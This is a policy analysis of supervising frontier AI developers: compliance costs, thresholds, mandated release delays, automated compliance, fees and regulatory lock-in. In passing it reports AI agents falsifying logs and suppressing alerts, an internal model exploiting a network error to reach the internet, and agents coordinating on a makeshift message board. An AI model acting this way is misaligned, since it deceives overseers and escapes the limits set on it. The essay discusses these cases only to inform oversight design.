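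Appointing a devil's advocate is easy but probably a weak safeguard. In an experiment Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups thought more originally when a member sincerely disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. A supervisor could hire real dissenters, but Segarra's dismissal suggests it would also need to protect them from their managers.

Outside reviewers also need protection. An inspector general inside the executive branch could inspect confidential files and report to Congress, but President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be better protected from a president because it works for Congress. It would need cleared staff who understand frontier models, and a legal right to see the supervisors' files before anything goes wrong.

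## What would compliance cost, and who would pay?

The government would have to pay for well-paid supervisors and reviewers with security clearances, but this is probably a small part of what supervision would cost. A developer would need compliance staff to write reports and answer officials' questions, and its engineers would lose working hours to interviews and record-keeping. Some models would come out later, and the company might drop some projects because it couldn't tell whether officials would approve them.

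Budgets and payrolls show what supervisors and compliance staff cost, and a company can estimate the hours its engineers spend on compliance. But nobody records the cost of delays and abandoned projects. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) points out that these lost opportunities may cost more in the long run, because lost growth compounds.

### What banks and nuclear plants pay

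Companies that want a rule repealed have a reason to exaggerate its cost, so Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, inferred the cost of US banking rules from banks' behaviour. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put stricter requirements on banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and stricter ones still on those with more than $50 billion. Before the act, there were 109 banks just above $10 billion for every 100 just below. Afterwards there were 42. A bank slightly over a threshold will shrink if that would reduce its profit less than obeying the rules would, but a bank far over it would lose too much by shrinking. The number of banks that shrink, and by how much, therefore gives a rough idea of what the rules cost.

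The economists put the cost at 0.41 per cent of annual profits for a bank with more than $10 billion in assets, and another 0.11 per cent above $50 billion. A bank with $50 billion in assets made about $800 million a year, so the rules cost it about $4.2 million, enough to pay 52 compliance officers. Surveys implied much higher costs. One by the magazine *Bank Director* implied 9.9 per cent of profits, or $79 million for the same bank, and one by the American Action Forum, a think tank, implied 1.8 per cent, or $14 million. The economists' estimate, inferred from banks' behaviour, is more believable, but it depends on a model of how banks choose their size. It also excludes the supervision costs that banks already bear below the two thresholds.

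Small banks devote a larger share of their spending to compliance than large banks do. In *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?*, Siems (2025) analysed ten years of surveys by the association of US state bank regulators, where he is chief economist. The smallest quarter of the banks attributed 11 to 15.5 per cent of their personnel costs to compliance, depending on the year. The largest quarter, which included banks with less than $1 billion in assets, attributed 5.6 to 9.6 per cent. For data-processing costs, the shares were 16.5 to 22 per cent for the smallest banks and 10 to 14 per cent for the largest, according to *Community banks need compliance relief from Washington*, an opinion piece in American Banker. The banks estimated these shares themselves, and only about one in ten took part, so the levels may be too high. The gap between small and large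 banks is more reliable, unless small banks exaggerate more.

Nuclear operators pay their regulator directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges roughly $5 million a year for each operating reactor, plus about $300 for every hour its staff spend on an operator's inspections and applications. Compliance can cost far more than these fees. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality requirements account for 23 per cent of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41 per cent of the cost of steel. For an AI developer, the equivalent expense might be a more secure data centre or a better-isolated place to test models.

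Few estimates exist of what it costs to comply with AI laws, and most concern duties other than those discussed here. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of compliance at about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the draft, estimated that the act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the Commission's supporting study disputed how the Center had used their figures. Both estimates predate the act's rules for general-purpose models. In California, a legislative analysis of a bill on chatbots for children put the cost of a proposed standards board at $7.5 million to $15 million a year, according to O'Keefe and Frazier.

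No comparable estimate for SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice is widely cited. SB 53's paperwork looks cheap for the companies it covers, though full supervision would cost more. If the paperwork took ten full-time employees at $400,000 each, it would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold.

### A $1 billion laboratory and a $20 billion one

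A hypothetical example shows how the costs might fall on developers of different sizes. These are the assumptions:

- **Supervisors:** Five companies each have a team of 20, close to the size that Bennett gives for the largest US banks in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. Each supervisor costs $400,000 a year, including overheads. The total is $40 million, which the companies share equally.
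- **Companies:** One laboratory spends $1 billion a year on research and has 500 technical staff. Another spends $20 billion and has 8,000.
- **Compliance department:** Each company spends $20 million a year on compliance staff and systems, whatever its size.
- **Employees' time:** A technical employee costs $500,000 a year and gives 1 per cent of working time, two or three days, to supervision.

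| Yearly cost | $1 billion laboratory | $20 billion laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the supervisors' budget | $8 million (0.8% of research spending) | $8 million (0.04%) |
| Compliance department | $20 million (2%) | $20 million (0.1%) |
| Employees' time | $2.5 million (0.25%) | $40 million (0.2%) |
| Total before delays and dropped projects | $30.5 million (3.05%) | $68 million (0.34%) |

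The large laboratory spends more than twice as much on compliance as the small one, but compliance takes up nine times as large a share of the small laboratory's research budget. The small laboratory could use the money it spends on its compliance department to hire 40 more researchers, a meaningful addition to its staff of 500.

Assuming a fixed $20 million probably exaggerates the gap. A laboratory with 8,000 technical staff runs more models and has more incidents to report, so its compliance department would probably be larger. The supervisors' budget may also be too low, because it leaves out computing. METR's six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of free access to models, as much as a supervisor costs for a year in this example.

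### Why stop at $999 million?

Julie Andersen Hill, the banking scholar who criticised embedded evaluators for lacking power, also has doubts about real bank supervision. According to 凤凰网科技, she says continuous supervision is expensive and may strengthen large companies that can absorb the cost while making it harder for small competitors to enter the market.

Lawmakers can limit this harm by exempting small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that a high enough spending threshold would spare start-ups and reduce the pressure towards market concentration. Without an exemption, a developer with a research budget of $300 million would spend almost 7 per cent of it on a $20 million compliance department. If the law covered only developers with research budgets of $1 billion or more, that share would be at most about 2 per cent, and with a $5 billion threshold it would be at most 0.4 per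 cent.

The threshold also gives some developers a reason to limit their research. Suppose spending more than $1 billion on research triggers $20 million in compliance costs. A developer planning to spend $1.01 billion would pay $30 million for its last $10 million of research, so it has a good reason to stop at $999 million. A developer planning to spend $1.5 billion would have to cut a third of its research to save $20 million, which would make no sense. The incentive is therefore strong only near the threshold, but there are so few frontier developers that even one company holding back could matter, and that company might be almost as capable as the ones officials supervise.

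Banks do respond to thresholds in this way. In 2019, US regulators replaced the single $50 billion line for large banks with several higher ones, with stricter rules at each. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found that banks then bunched less below $50 billion and began to bunch below $100 billion and, less clearly, $250 billion. Some banks still grew past $100 billion, five in the years after the change compared with four in the years before it. Banks grew past the old $50 billion line about twice as often as before.

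Some banks seem to make acquisitions to get past a regulatory threshold. Nicoletti, Iselin and Ballew found in *Bright Lines* that after Dodd-Frank, banks approaching $10 billion in assets were more likely to make an acquisition than similar banks had been before. They also paid more and bought larger banks. This makes sense if banks facing a fixed compliance cost want to spread it over more business. An AI developer near a threshold might likewise merge with a rival, which would leave fewer independent laboratories.

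Such effects can be real but small. When Alvero and colleagues simulated the banking industry with and without Dodd-Frank, the act reduced the number of banks by only 0.18 per cent. Big banks gained market share, even though they faced the strictest rules, because medium-sized banks limited their growth and fewer small ones entered. The effects might be larger in frontier AI, because it has fewer companies and supervision could involve larger fixed costs.

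Phasing in the duties would weaken a developer's incentive to stop growing just below a threshold. A law might require reporting that costs $5 million once a developer spends $1 billion on research, and full supervision at $5 billion. It should also adjust its thresholds over time. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that bank associations want US regulators to raise their size thresholds to reflect growth and inflation since 2019, then index them automatically. Inflation would be a poor index for AI because spending on the largest training runs has grown several-fold in a year. Lawmakers could instead link the thresholds to what the leading developers spend, but those developers would then influence who else the law covered.

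Checking which companies fall below a threshold also costs money. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that regulators would have to audit how companies train their models to find out whether a compute threshold applied, which would burden companies substantially without making them any safer. Officials can verify a research budget more easily, though disputes over what counts as research would remain.

### Waiting 60 to 90 days

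A delayed release can cost far more than a compliance department. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $300 million in profit each month until its successor replaces it. If approval delays the release by a month and the successor arrives on schedule, the developer loses $300 million, 15 times the cost of the compliance department in the example. If the successor also slips by a month, the developer still earns most of that profit, but later.

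A document that seems cheap to produce can still take years, as with the environmental impact statements that US agencies write before major federal projects. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a 2014 report by Congress's auditors, which found that a statement typically cost $250,000 to $2 million and took an average of 1,675 days, more than four and a half years.

In November, Amodei proposed a different kind of delay, in which a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The aim is to prevent AI from improving itself in a fast, uncontrolled cycle. If the rule delayed only this use, the developer could still sell the stronger model while it waited.

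Research would continue with the older model during the wait, so the developer would lose only the extra progress the new model would have added. Measured in days of work at the old pace, that loss is the length of the wait multiplied by the speed-up minus one. If the new model doubled the pace of research, a 90-day wait would lose 90 days of progress. If it made research 1.3 times as fast, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lose 18 to 27 days, and if it made research five times as fast, the same wait would lose 240 to 360 days. Waiting therefore loses the most progress when AI is accelerating research the most, which is also when people have the strongest reason to want time for checks.

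A careful company would spend some of that time testing anyway. If the tests take 45 days, a 60-day rule adds only 15. A company that skips tests may also have to stop later. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused some of its training to strengthen its safeguards.

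How much waiting costs a company depends heavily on whether its rivals wait too. A company that waits alone may lose customers and staff to competitors that don't, and an agreement among companies to wait together could raise antitrust questions. A statute could avoid much of this trouble by imposing the same wait on every American developer. None would then fall behind the others, and the main burden would fall on people who get the benefits of later models a few weeks late.

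An American statute would not bind developers abroad. Suppose American laboratories are 180 days ahead of a foreign rival that doesn't wait but otherwise progresses equally fast. If each new model made research 1.3 times as fast, each 90-day wait would use up 27 days of the lead, and American laboratories would still be ahead after six waits. If each new model doubled the pace of research, two waits would use up the lead.

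Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls while seeking a safety agreement with China. Waiting would use up the US lead, but the controls could protect it. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't oblige Chinese developers to wait.

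The benefit of a delay also depends on what people do during it. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, thinks short delays to complete safety tests are a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals to require developers to release a model publicly three to nine months before using it in their own research, because customers may never encounter the dangers that arise when a model has access to a laboratory's training systems. A 90-day delay would have the same weakness if nobody used it to test for those dangers.

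### Projects that never start

Official discretion can stop a project before any official has made a decision. Suppose a new kind of agent would cost $100 million to develop and would earn $130 million if officials allowed its release. If the company thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of approval, its expected earnings are $91 million, so it drops the project, even though officials would probably have approved it.

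If officials could give a reliable answer early, after the company had spent $10 million, the company would risk only that amount. On average it would gain $18 million by going ahead, so it would probably start. Bank supervisors already give this kind of informal advice, and it is one advantage that Wills's approach could have over a single yes-or-no decision at the end. But the advice has to be dependable, because if a new supervisor could reverse it, the company would again be risking more than the first $10 million.

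Outside researchers can sometimes measure the products lost to regulation. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the EU's data-protection law drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and cut consumers' benefits from the app market by about a third. Some of those apps may have handled personal data badly, so losing them may also have had benefits. It would be even harder to judge whether an abandoned frontier AI project would have helped or harmed the public.

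### Can AI do the paperwork?

Much compliance work consists of testing, reading and writing on a computer, which AI models can increasingly do. O'Keefe and Frazier expect them to test other models, monitor for incidents, draft reports and correspond with regulators. The two usually disagree about AI regulation, but agree that cheaper compliance would ease the trade-off between safety and innovation. If AI cut the cost of a compliance department from $20 million to $5 million, the laboratory in the example would spend 0.5 per cent of its $1 billion research budget on compliance instead of 2 per cent. It would also have much less reason to stay under a threshold.

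They suggest that some laws should take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, a condition they call an automatability trigger. Their example is a law against exporting the weights of a model that would greatly help a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. Experts now do much of the testing for this risk by hand, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test was available for no more than $10,000 per model. The test would have to miss no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of harmless ones.

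People would still need to review the results of such a test. If developers submitted 200 models and two were dangerous, a 1 per cent error rate would produce about two false alarms, so roughly half of the flagged models would be harmless.

The larger drawback, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that the danger might arrive before the cheap test exists, leaving the country with no law in force when it needs one. They also warn that someone could misuse the test to train a model to design pathogens better.

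Some costs would remain however good the models became. Software can't physically guard a data centre, replace the human participants that some tests need, or shorten a 90-day wait set by law. That wait may be the largest cost, and automation would do the least to reduce it.

OpenAI's agents falsified logs and suppressed alerts, so a company also needs a reason to trust the model that does the checking. A developer that let one of its own models certify another would have to pay for independent checks. Officials could use AI to read the extra reports, but they might also demand more of them because each one takes so little work.

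In January 2026, Marino and Lane argued in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that only algorithms could keep AI systems compliant at the necessary speed and scale, but that researchers had yet to specify how those algorithms should work. Models have improved greatly since then, but legislators would still be unwise to budget for savings from automation that have not arrived. LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* concedes that it is hard to say when those savings will come or how fast costs will fall in the meantime.

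### Fees or taxes?

Financial regulators usually charge the companies they oversee, as Bennett notes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees. The main argument for charging fees is fairness, since a company that creates a risk and profits from it should pay for the oversight. Fees also protect a supervisor from a legislature that wants to weaken it without openly repealing the law.

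Funding the supervisor through taxes would make it less dependent on a handful of companies. Taxpayers have reason to contribute, because they benefit if supervision prevents a disaster. The choice between taxes and fees matters more for the supervisor's independence than for the public finances, because $40 million is a tiny sum in the federal budget. A tax-funded supervisor has to ask politicians for money every year, while one that relies on fees may worry about losing the companies that pay them. Congress could reduce both risks by setting a compulsory fee in law and letting the agency spend the money without a yearly vote.

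The formula for the fee matters most to the smallest company. Suppose the five companies are the $1 billion laboratory and four that each spend $20 billion on research. If they shared the $40 million in proportion to research spending, the small laboratory would pay about $0.5 million instead of an equal share of $8 million, and each large one would pay about $9.9 million. The small laboratory's total cost would fall from 3.05 to 2.3 per cent of its research budget. Most of the cost would remain because it would still need its own compliance department.

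Hourly charges would be a worse choice. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants for the time its staff spend on a review, so a company with an unfamiliar reactor design may have to pay for the time officials take to learn how it works. In 2024, Congress ordered a lower hourly rate for applicants with advanced reactors. If an AI regulator billed by the hour, developers would have a reason not to ask for advice early, when a reliable answer could save them the most money.

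## Would an early regime be hard to change later?

A developer that has spent $20 million on compliance staff and systems has some reason to want the rules to stay as they are, even if it opposed them at first. This is one source of path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder or more expensive to adopt. If path dependence is strong, lawmakers who set up AI supervision in 2027 will also decide much of what it looks like in 2047.

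The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, uses the term "increasing returns" for processes in which each step down a path makes another step the same way more likely. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red starts at 50 per cent, but after three reds in a row it is 80 per cent. If the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, one more red moves the chance by only half a percentage point, so luck in the first few draws largely settles the final mix.

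He borrows four causes of increasing returns from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied technologies, and all four could apply to AI supervision. Setting up a system is expensive, and the investment pays off only while the rules last. Officials and compliance staff learn the system, and much of that knowledge would be useless under another. Each new law that uses the same definitions makes it more convenient for the next legislature to use them too. And people plan around the rules they expect to last. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation, although no law requires it yet. A company that had invested that much would probably lobby to keep a law requiring it.

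Markets can correct bad early choices, because an investor can back a better product and take the old one's customers. Pierson thinks politics has much weaker ways to correct them. An agency rarely faces a rival that could replace it, and it is hard to tell why a policy failed. People who create an agency may also make it hard to change because they fear their opponents will later control it.

Politicians' short horizons make an early regime even harder to change later. Suppose a better rule would save a developer $4 million a year. If switching cost $5 million in the regime's first year, the developer would recover the money in 15 months. Ten years later, after the developer has built its software and contracts around the old rule, switching might cost $20 million and take five years to pay off. A politician facing an election in two years could point to net savings from the early switch,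 but the late one would still be a net loss by then.

Pierson accepts that some early choices can be reversed. Governments can sometimes force everyone to change at once, as Britain's did when it adopted the metric system, though he thinks this works best when switching is easy.

### Too early to know, too late to act

Leaving AI developers alone can also become hard to reverse. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a dilemma that Genus and Stirling examine in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control is "costly and slow".

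Opponents of early supervision emphasise how little is known, and warn that officials who supervise now might lock in immature practices. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give an example in *From Principles to Rules*. Developers had mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Newer research suggested that altering how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. If a rule in 2022 had required training on ratings, money would have kept going to the older method.

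Opponents also expect the supervisor's responsibilities to grow, and Wills concedes that this could increase the burden on companies and distract officials from the worst risks. People worried about children's chatbots or lost jobs will take their complaints to an agency with "AI" in its name, and politicians will find it easier to give that agency another duty than to create a new agency.

Supporters of acting early emphasise that control becomes slow if governments wait. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should prepare to regulate without imposing heavy rules yet. Governments would collect information, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models and write definitions that officials can update without a new statute. This capacity takes a long time to build, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. After a disaster,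 its legislature might have to write rules in weeks, with no officials who had ever examined a developer's internal workings.

Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. That is plausible for a government testing laboratory, but less so for supervisors who can demand almost any document. Any agency also acquires staff who want it to survive. Still, redirecting a hundred officials should be easier than replacing a detailed rulebook that every developer has built its systems around. While governments wait, developers also grow richer and gain more customers who depend on them, which makes later rules harder to pass.

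Experience with other technologies suggests that late control often works. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that Collingridge's dilemma is real but not disabling. Regulators did well when new products caused harm in familiar ways. For example, they began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they caught up. They also succeeded with nuclear power and aviation, where relatively few, competent organisations could build in several layers of protection. They had more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm and with broad, poorly defined technological capabilities.

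Frontier AI has features of both groups. Few companies develop it, but its capabilities are broad, and its dangers include unfamiliar ones, such as agents coordinating on an improvised message board. Catching up late also works only if people can repair the damage. Nobody can recall a stolen model or an engineered virus, so the case for acting early is strongest for dangers like these.

### How American banks got so many supervisors

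US bank supervision developed mostly in response to emergencies. Congress created the OCC in 1863, partly to help finance the Civil War. It founded the Federal Reserve in 1913, after the panic of 1907, and the FDIC in 1933, after thousands of banks failed. Savings and loan associations got their own federal supervisor in 1932. Congress replaced it in 1989, after much of the industry collapsed. After the 2008 crisis, a single law abolished the replacement and created a new bureau to protect consumers. The states continued to supervise the banks they chartered.

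Each US banking agency was a reasonable response to a problem of its time, but few people would design the same system from scratch. The Clinton administration proposed a single banking commission in 1993, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee proposed something similar in 2009. Both plans failed, partly because existing agencies and many banks objected.

Bank supervisors' duties grew as well. In 1977 Congress told them to assess how well banks served poorer neighbourhoods, and they also check banks' defences against money laundering. Both duties may be worthwhile, but they have little to do with whether a bank will fail.

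Changing what examiners look for has been much easier. Since 2025, US agencies have shifted their attention from processes to material financial risks without merging or closing any agencies. Lawmakers should therefore worry more about which agency they choose for AI than about its first examination manual. Even the choice of agency is not always permanent. Britain moved bank supervision from the Bank of England to a new authority in 1998 and back to the Bank in 2013. A British government with a majority in Parliament can make such changes more easily than a US president, who needs both houses of Congress.

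Nuclear power regulation also changed unevenly. The Atomic Energy Act, passed after the Second World War, gave the US government a monopoly on fissionable materials that effectively kept private companies out of nuclear power. Congress amended the law in 1954 to encourage them, with mixed results, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology. But one commission continued to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety until Congress split it in 1974. Companies stood to profit from the 1954 change, whereas the benefits of the split were spread thinly across the public.

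This history supports Bennett's warning that banking and nuclear power may be supervised so closely for political reasons, such as public fear of nuclear accidents, rather than because close supervision is the best approach. Pierson warns more generally that an institution may survive because of an early chance event or an advantage that disappeared long ago, so people who say it exists because it works need to check its history. The studies comparing banks that received more supervision with banks that received less are therefore better evidence for supervising AI than the survival of bank supervision since 1863.

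### The number that outlived its order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Schuett and colleagues noted that no system at the time was that advanced. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states kept using its threshold. California's legislators had already used it in SB 1047, which was vetoed, and used it again in SB 53. New York and Illinois then adopted it too.

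The coordination effect that Pierson describes gave these states a reason to use the threshold of 10^26 operations despite its well-known technical flaws, even if they didn't agree that models become dangerous at that point. A state that picked another number would have had to defend it from scratch, and developers would have complained about conflicting definitions.

Federal drafts have also borrowed from the states. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it used the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's SB 53 and the same casualty and damage figures to define a catastrophic risk. The draft also required developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used internally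 will circumvent oversight, another subject from SB 53.

Not every proposal keeps the 10^26 threshold. In June, Amodei suggested that a federal law should cover models above 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, if the developer also has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The proposal still uses the $500 million figure from the state laws.

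Shared definitions save companies money but make mistakes harder to correct. If 10^26 proves a bad threshold, three state legislatures will have to change it, and in each state a developer can object that the new number would differ from the other two states'. The EU's AI Act makes correction easier by letting the Commission adjust the threshold without new legislation, the kind of flexibility Winter and Bullock want. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but legislators would still have to pass them.

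### Should a federal law override the states?

Congress could replace the state laws all at once through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The June draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use or deployment. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general able to enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call pointed out that the bill did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

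Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the draft would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group was then running advertisements in Trahan's home state against preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it did too little to justify overriding the states.

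By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bargain that would have overridden state AI laws but given AI companies a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of the three state frontier laws lets officials block a model. Federal bills have therefore taken much of their vocabulary from the states, but the state laws have not limited how far those bills go.

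A single federal law would spare developers from following several sets of rules, and it could correct a bad definition everywhere at once. But it would end some useful experiments. Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, so a preemption law passed in 2027 could cancel them before anyone learned whether they worked. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge recommended keeping several options open for this kind of reason.

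Under Amodei's June proposal, a federal law would override state law only if it were at least as strong as Anthropic's framework, and only on the safety functions it covers. State child safety laws, for example, would remain in force. But legislators have good reason to resist using one company's framework to judge whether a federal law is strong enough.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose a way to begin without writing immature practices into law. A regulator would start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and watch closely how developers complied. A developer might submit a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. As good practices emerged and officials gained expertise, the regulator would replace more of the principles with specific rules. Some requirements, such as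 what information a developer must report about a model, could be specific rules from the start.

The proposal rests on seven assumptions, most of which still hold.

| Assumption in 2024 | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Yes. OpenAI staff saw warning signs before the Hugging Face breach without understanding their importance |
| Many safety practices are immature | Yes for judging how dangerous a model is, but less so for keeping logs, controlling access and reporting incidents |
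| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Mostly, though outside evaluators such as METR can contribute when developers let them in |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Yes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened earlier safety commitments |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Yes in the United States. The EU has had stronger powers to demand information since August |
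| Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Unproven, because assessment also requires some standard |
| Developers can handle regulatory uncertainty | The largest can afford it, but unpredictable federal interventions have made clearer rules more attractive to them |

Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if officials already knew which safety measures worked, if people outside the companies could develop such measures equally well, and if legal certainty were a key aim. Those federal interventions have made certainty more important than it was in 2024. Some measures are also ready to become rules. A regulator could require tamper-proof logs and set a deadline for incident reports today, while using principles to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

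The plan's main weakness is that nothing forces the regulator to move from principles to rules. Officials might prefer to keep their discretion, and companies that had adapted to it might not object. US banks, for example, had federal supervisors for more than a century before they had a binding capital ratio. In American nuclear regulation, by contrast, in-house experts wrote concrete rules at the start, and the regulator later modified them to rely more on principles. Both regimes eventually changed, but this took decades, which is much too slow for AI.

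### Expiry dates, reviews and narrow mandates

A law with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it. The US Patriot Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, when the public still knew little about how the government used them. One of the other two allowed the government to collect business records. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that officials had used this power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and its next expiry date gave critics in Congress the leverage to end that practice. The deadline was most useful once people outside the agencies had evidence of how the power was used.

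A useful law can also expire because of an unrelated dispute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would have extended it to 2035. Roll Call reported in June 2026 that political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were among the obstacles to a long-term renewal. If a supervision law lapsed like this, experienced examiners might leave, and developers might stop handing over documents.

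Congress can also ignore an expiry date. The formal authorisation of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, ran out in 2013, but Congress kept funding the agency for years afterwards. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had protected established airlines from competition for four decades, did close on schedule. A 1978 law removed the board's main powers in stages before abolishing it at the end of 1984. By then, airlines had adjusted to competition, so few people had a reason to save it.

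For AI, expiry dates are probably best applied to the most intrusive powers. The power to block a release might expire after four years, while the duties to keep records and report incidents continue. Legislators would then have evidence when debating whether to renew the power, and some supervision would continue even if they deadlocked.

Scheduled reviews are less disruptive, but agencies and legislatures can ignore them more easily. A 1996 law makes US bank regulators review their rules at least every ten years. The review that ended in 2017 mostly led to modest changes, such as letting banks make larger property loans without a full appraisal. Texas gives its reviews more force by combining them with expiry dates. A legislative commission examines each covered agency, usually every 12 years, and most of these agencies close unless the legislature renews them. Texas has abolished or merged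 more than 80 agencies since it adopted the system in 1977, though many were small. A 12-year cycle would be far too long for AI. A review every two years, by people who don't work for the supervisor, would be more useful if the legislature had to vote on its recommendations.

A narrow mandate can stop an agency from expanding its own remit, but it doesn't bind later legislators. The Securities and Exchange Commission exists mainly to protect investors and keep markets fair, but in 2010 Congress ordered it to make companies disclose whether their products contained minerals that might finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The June draft of the federal AI law combined frontier safety with measures on jobs, so an AI supervisor might have a broad mandate from the start.

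Wills wants supervisors to concentrate on the most serious risks and leave other problems to other regulators. This is easier if those regulators exist and have enough staff to deal with complaints about, say, chatbots and children. Congress divided bank regulation in a similar way in 2010, when it moved much of consumer protection to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Bank supervisors could then concentrate more on safety, but large banks had one more agency to answer to.
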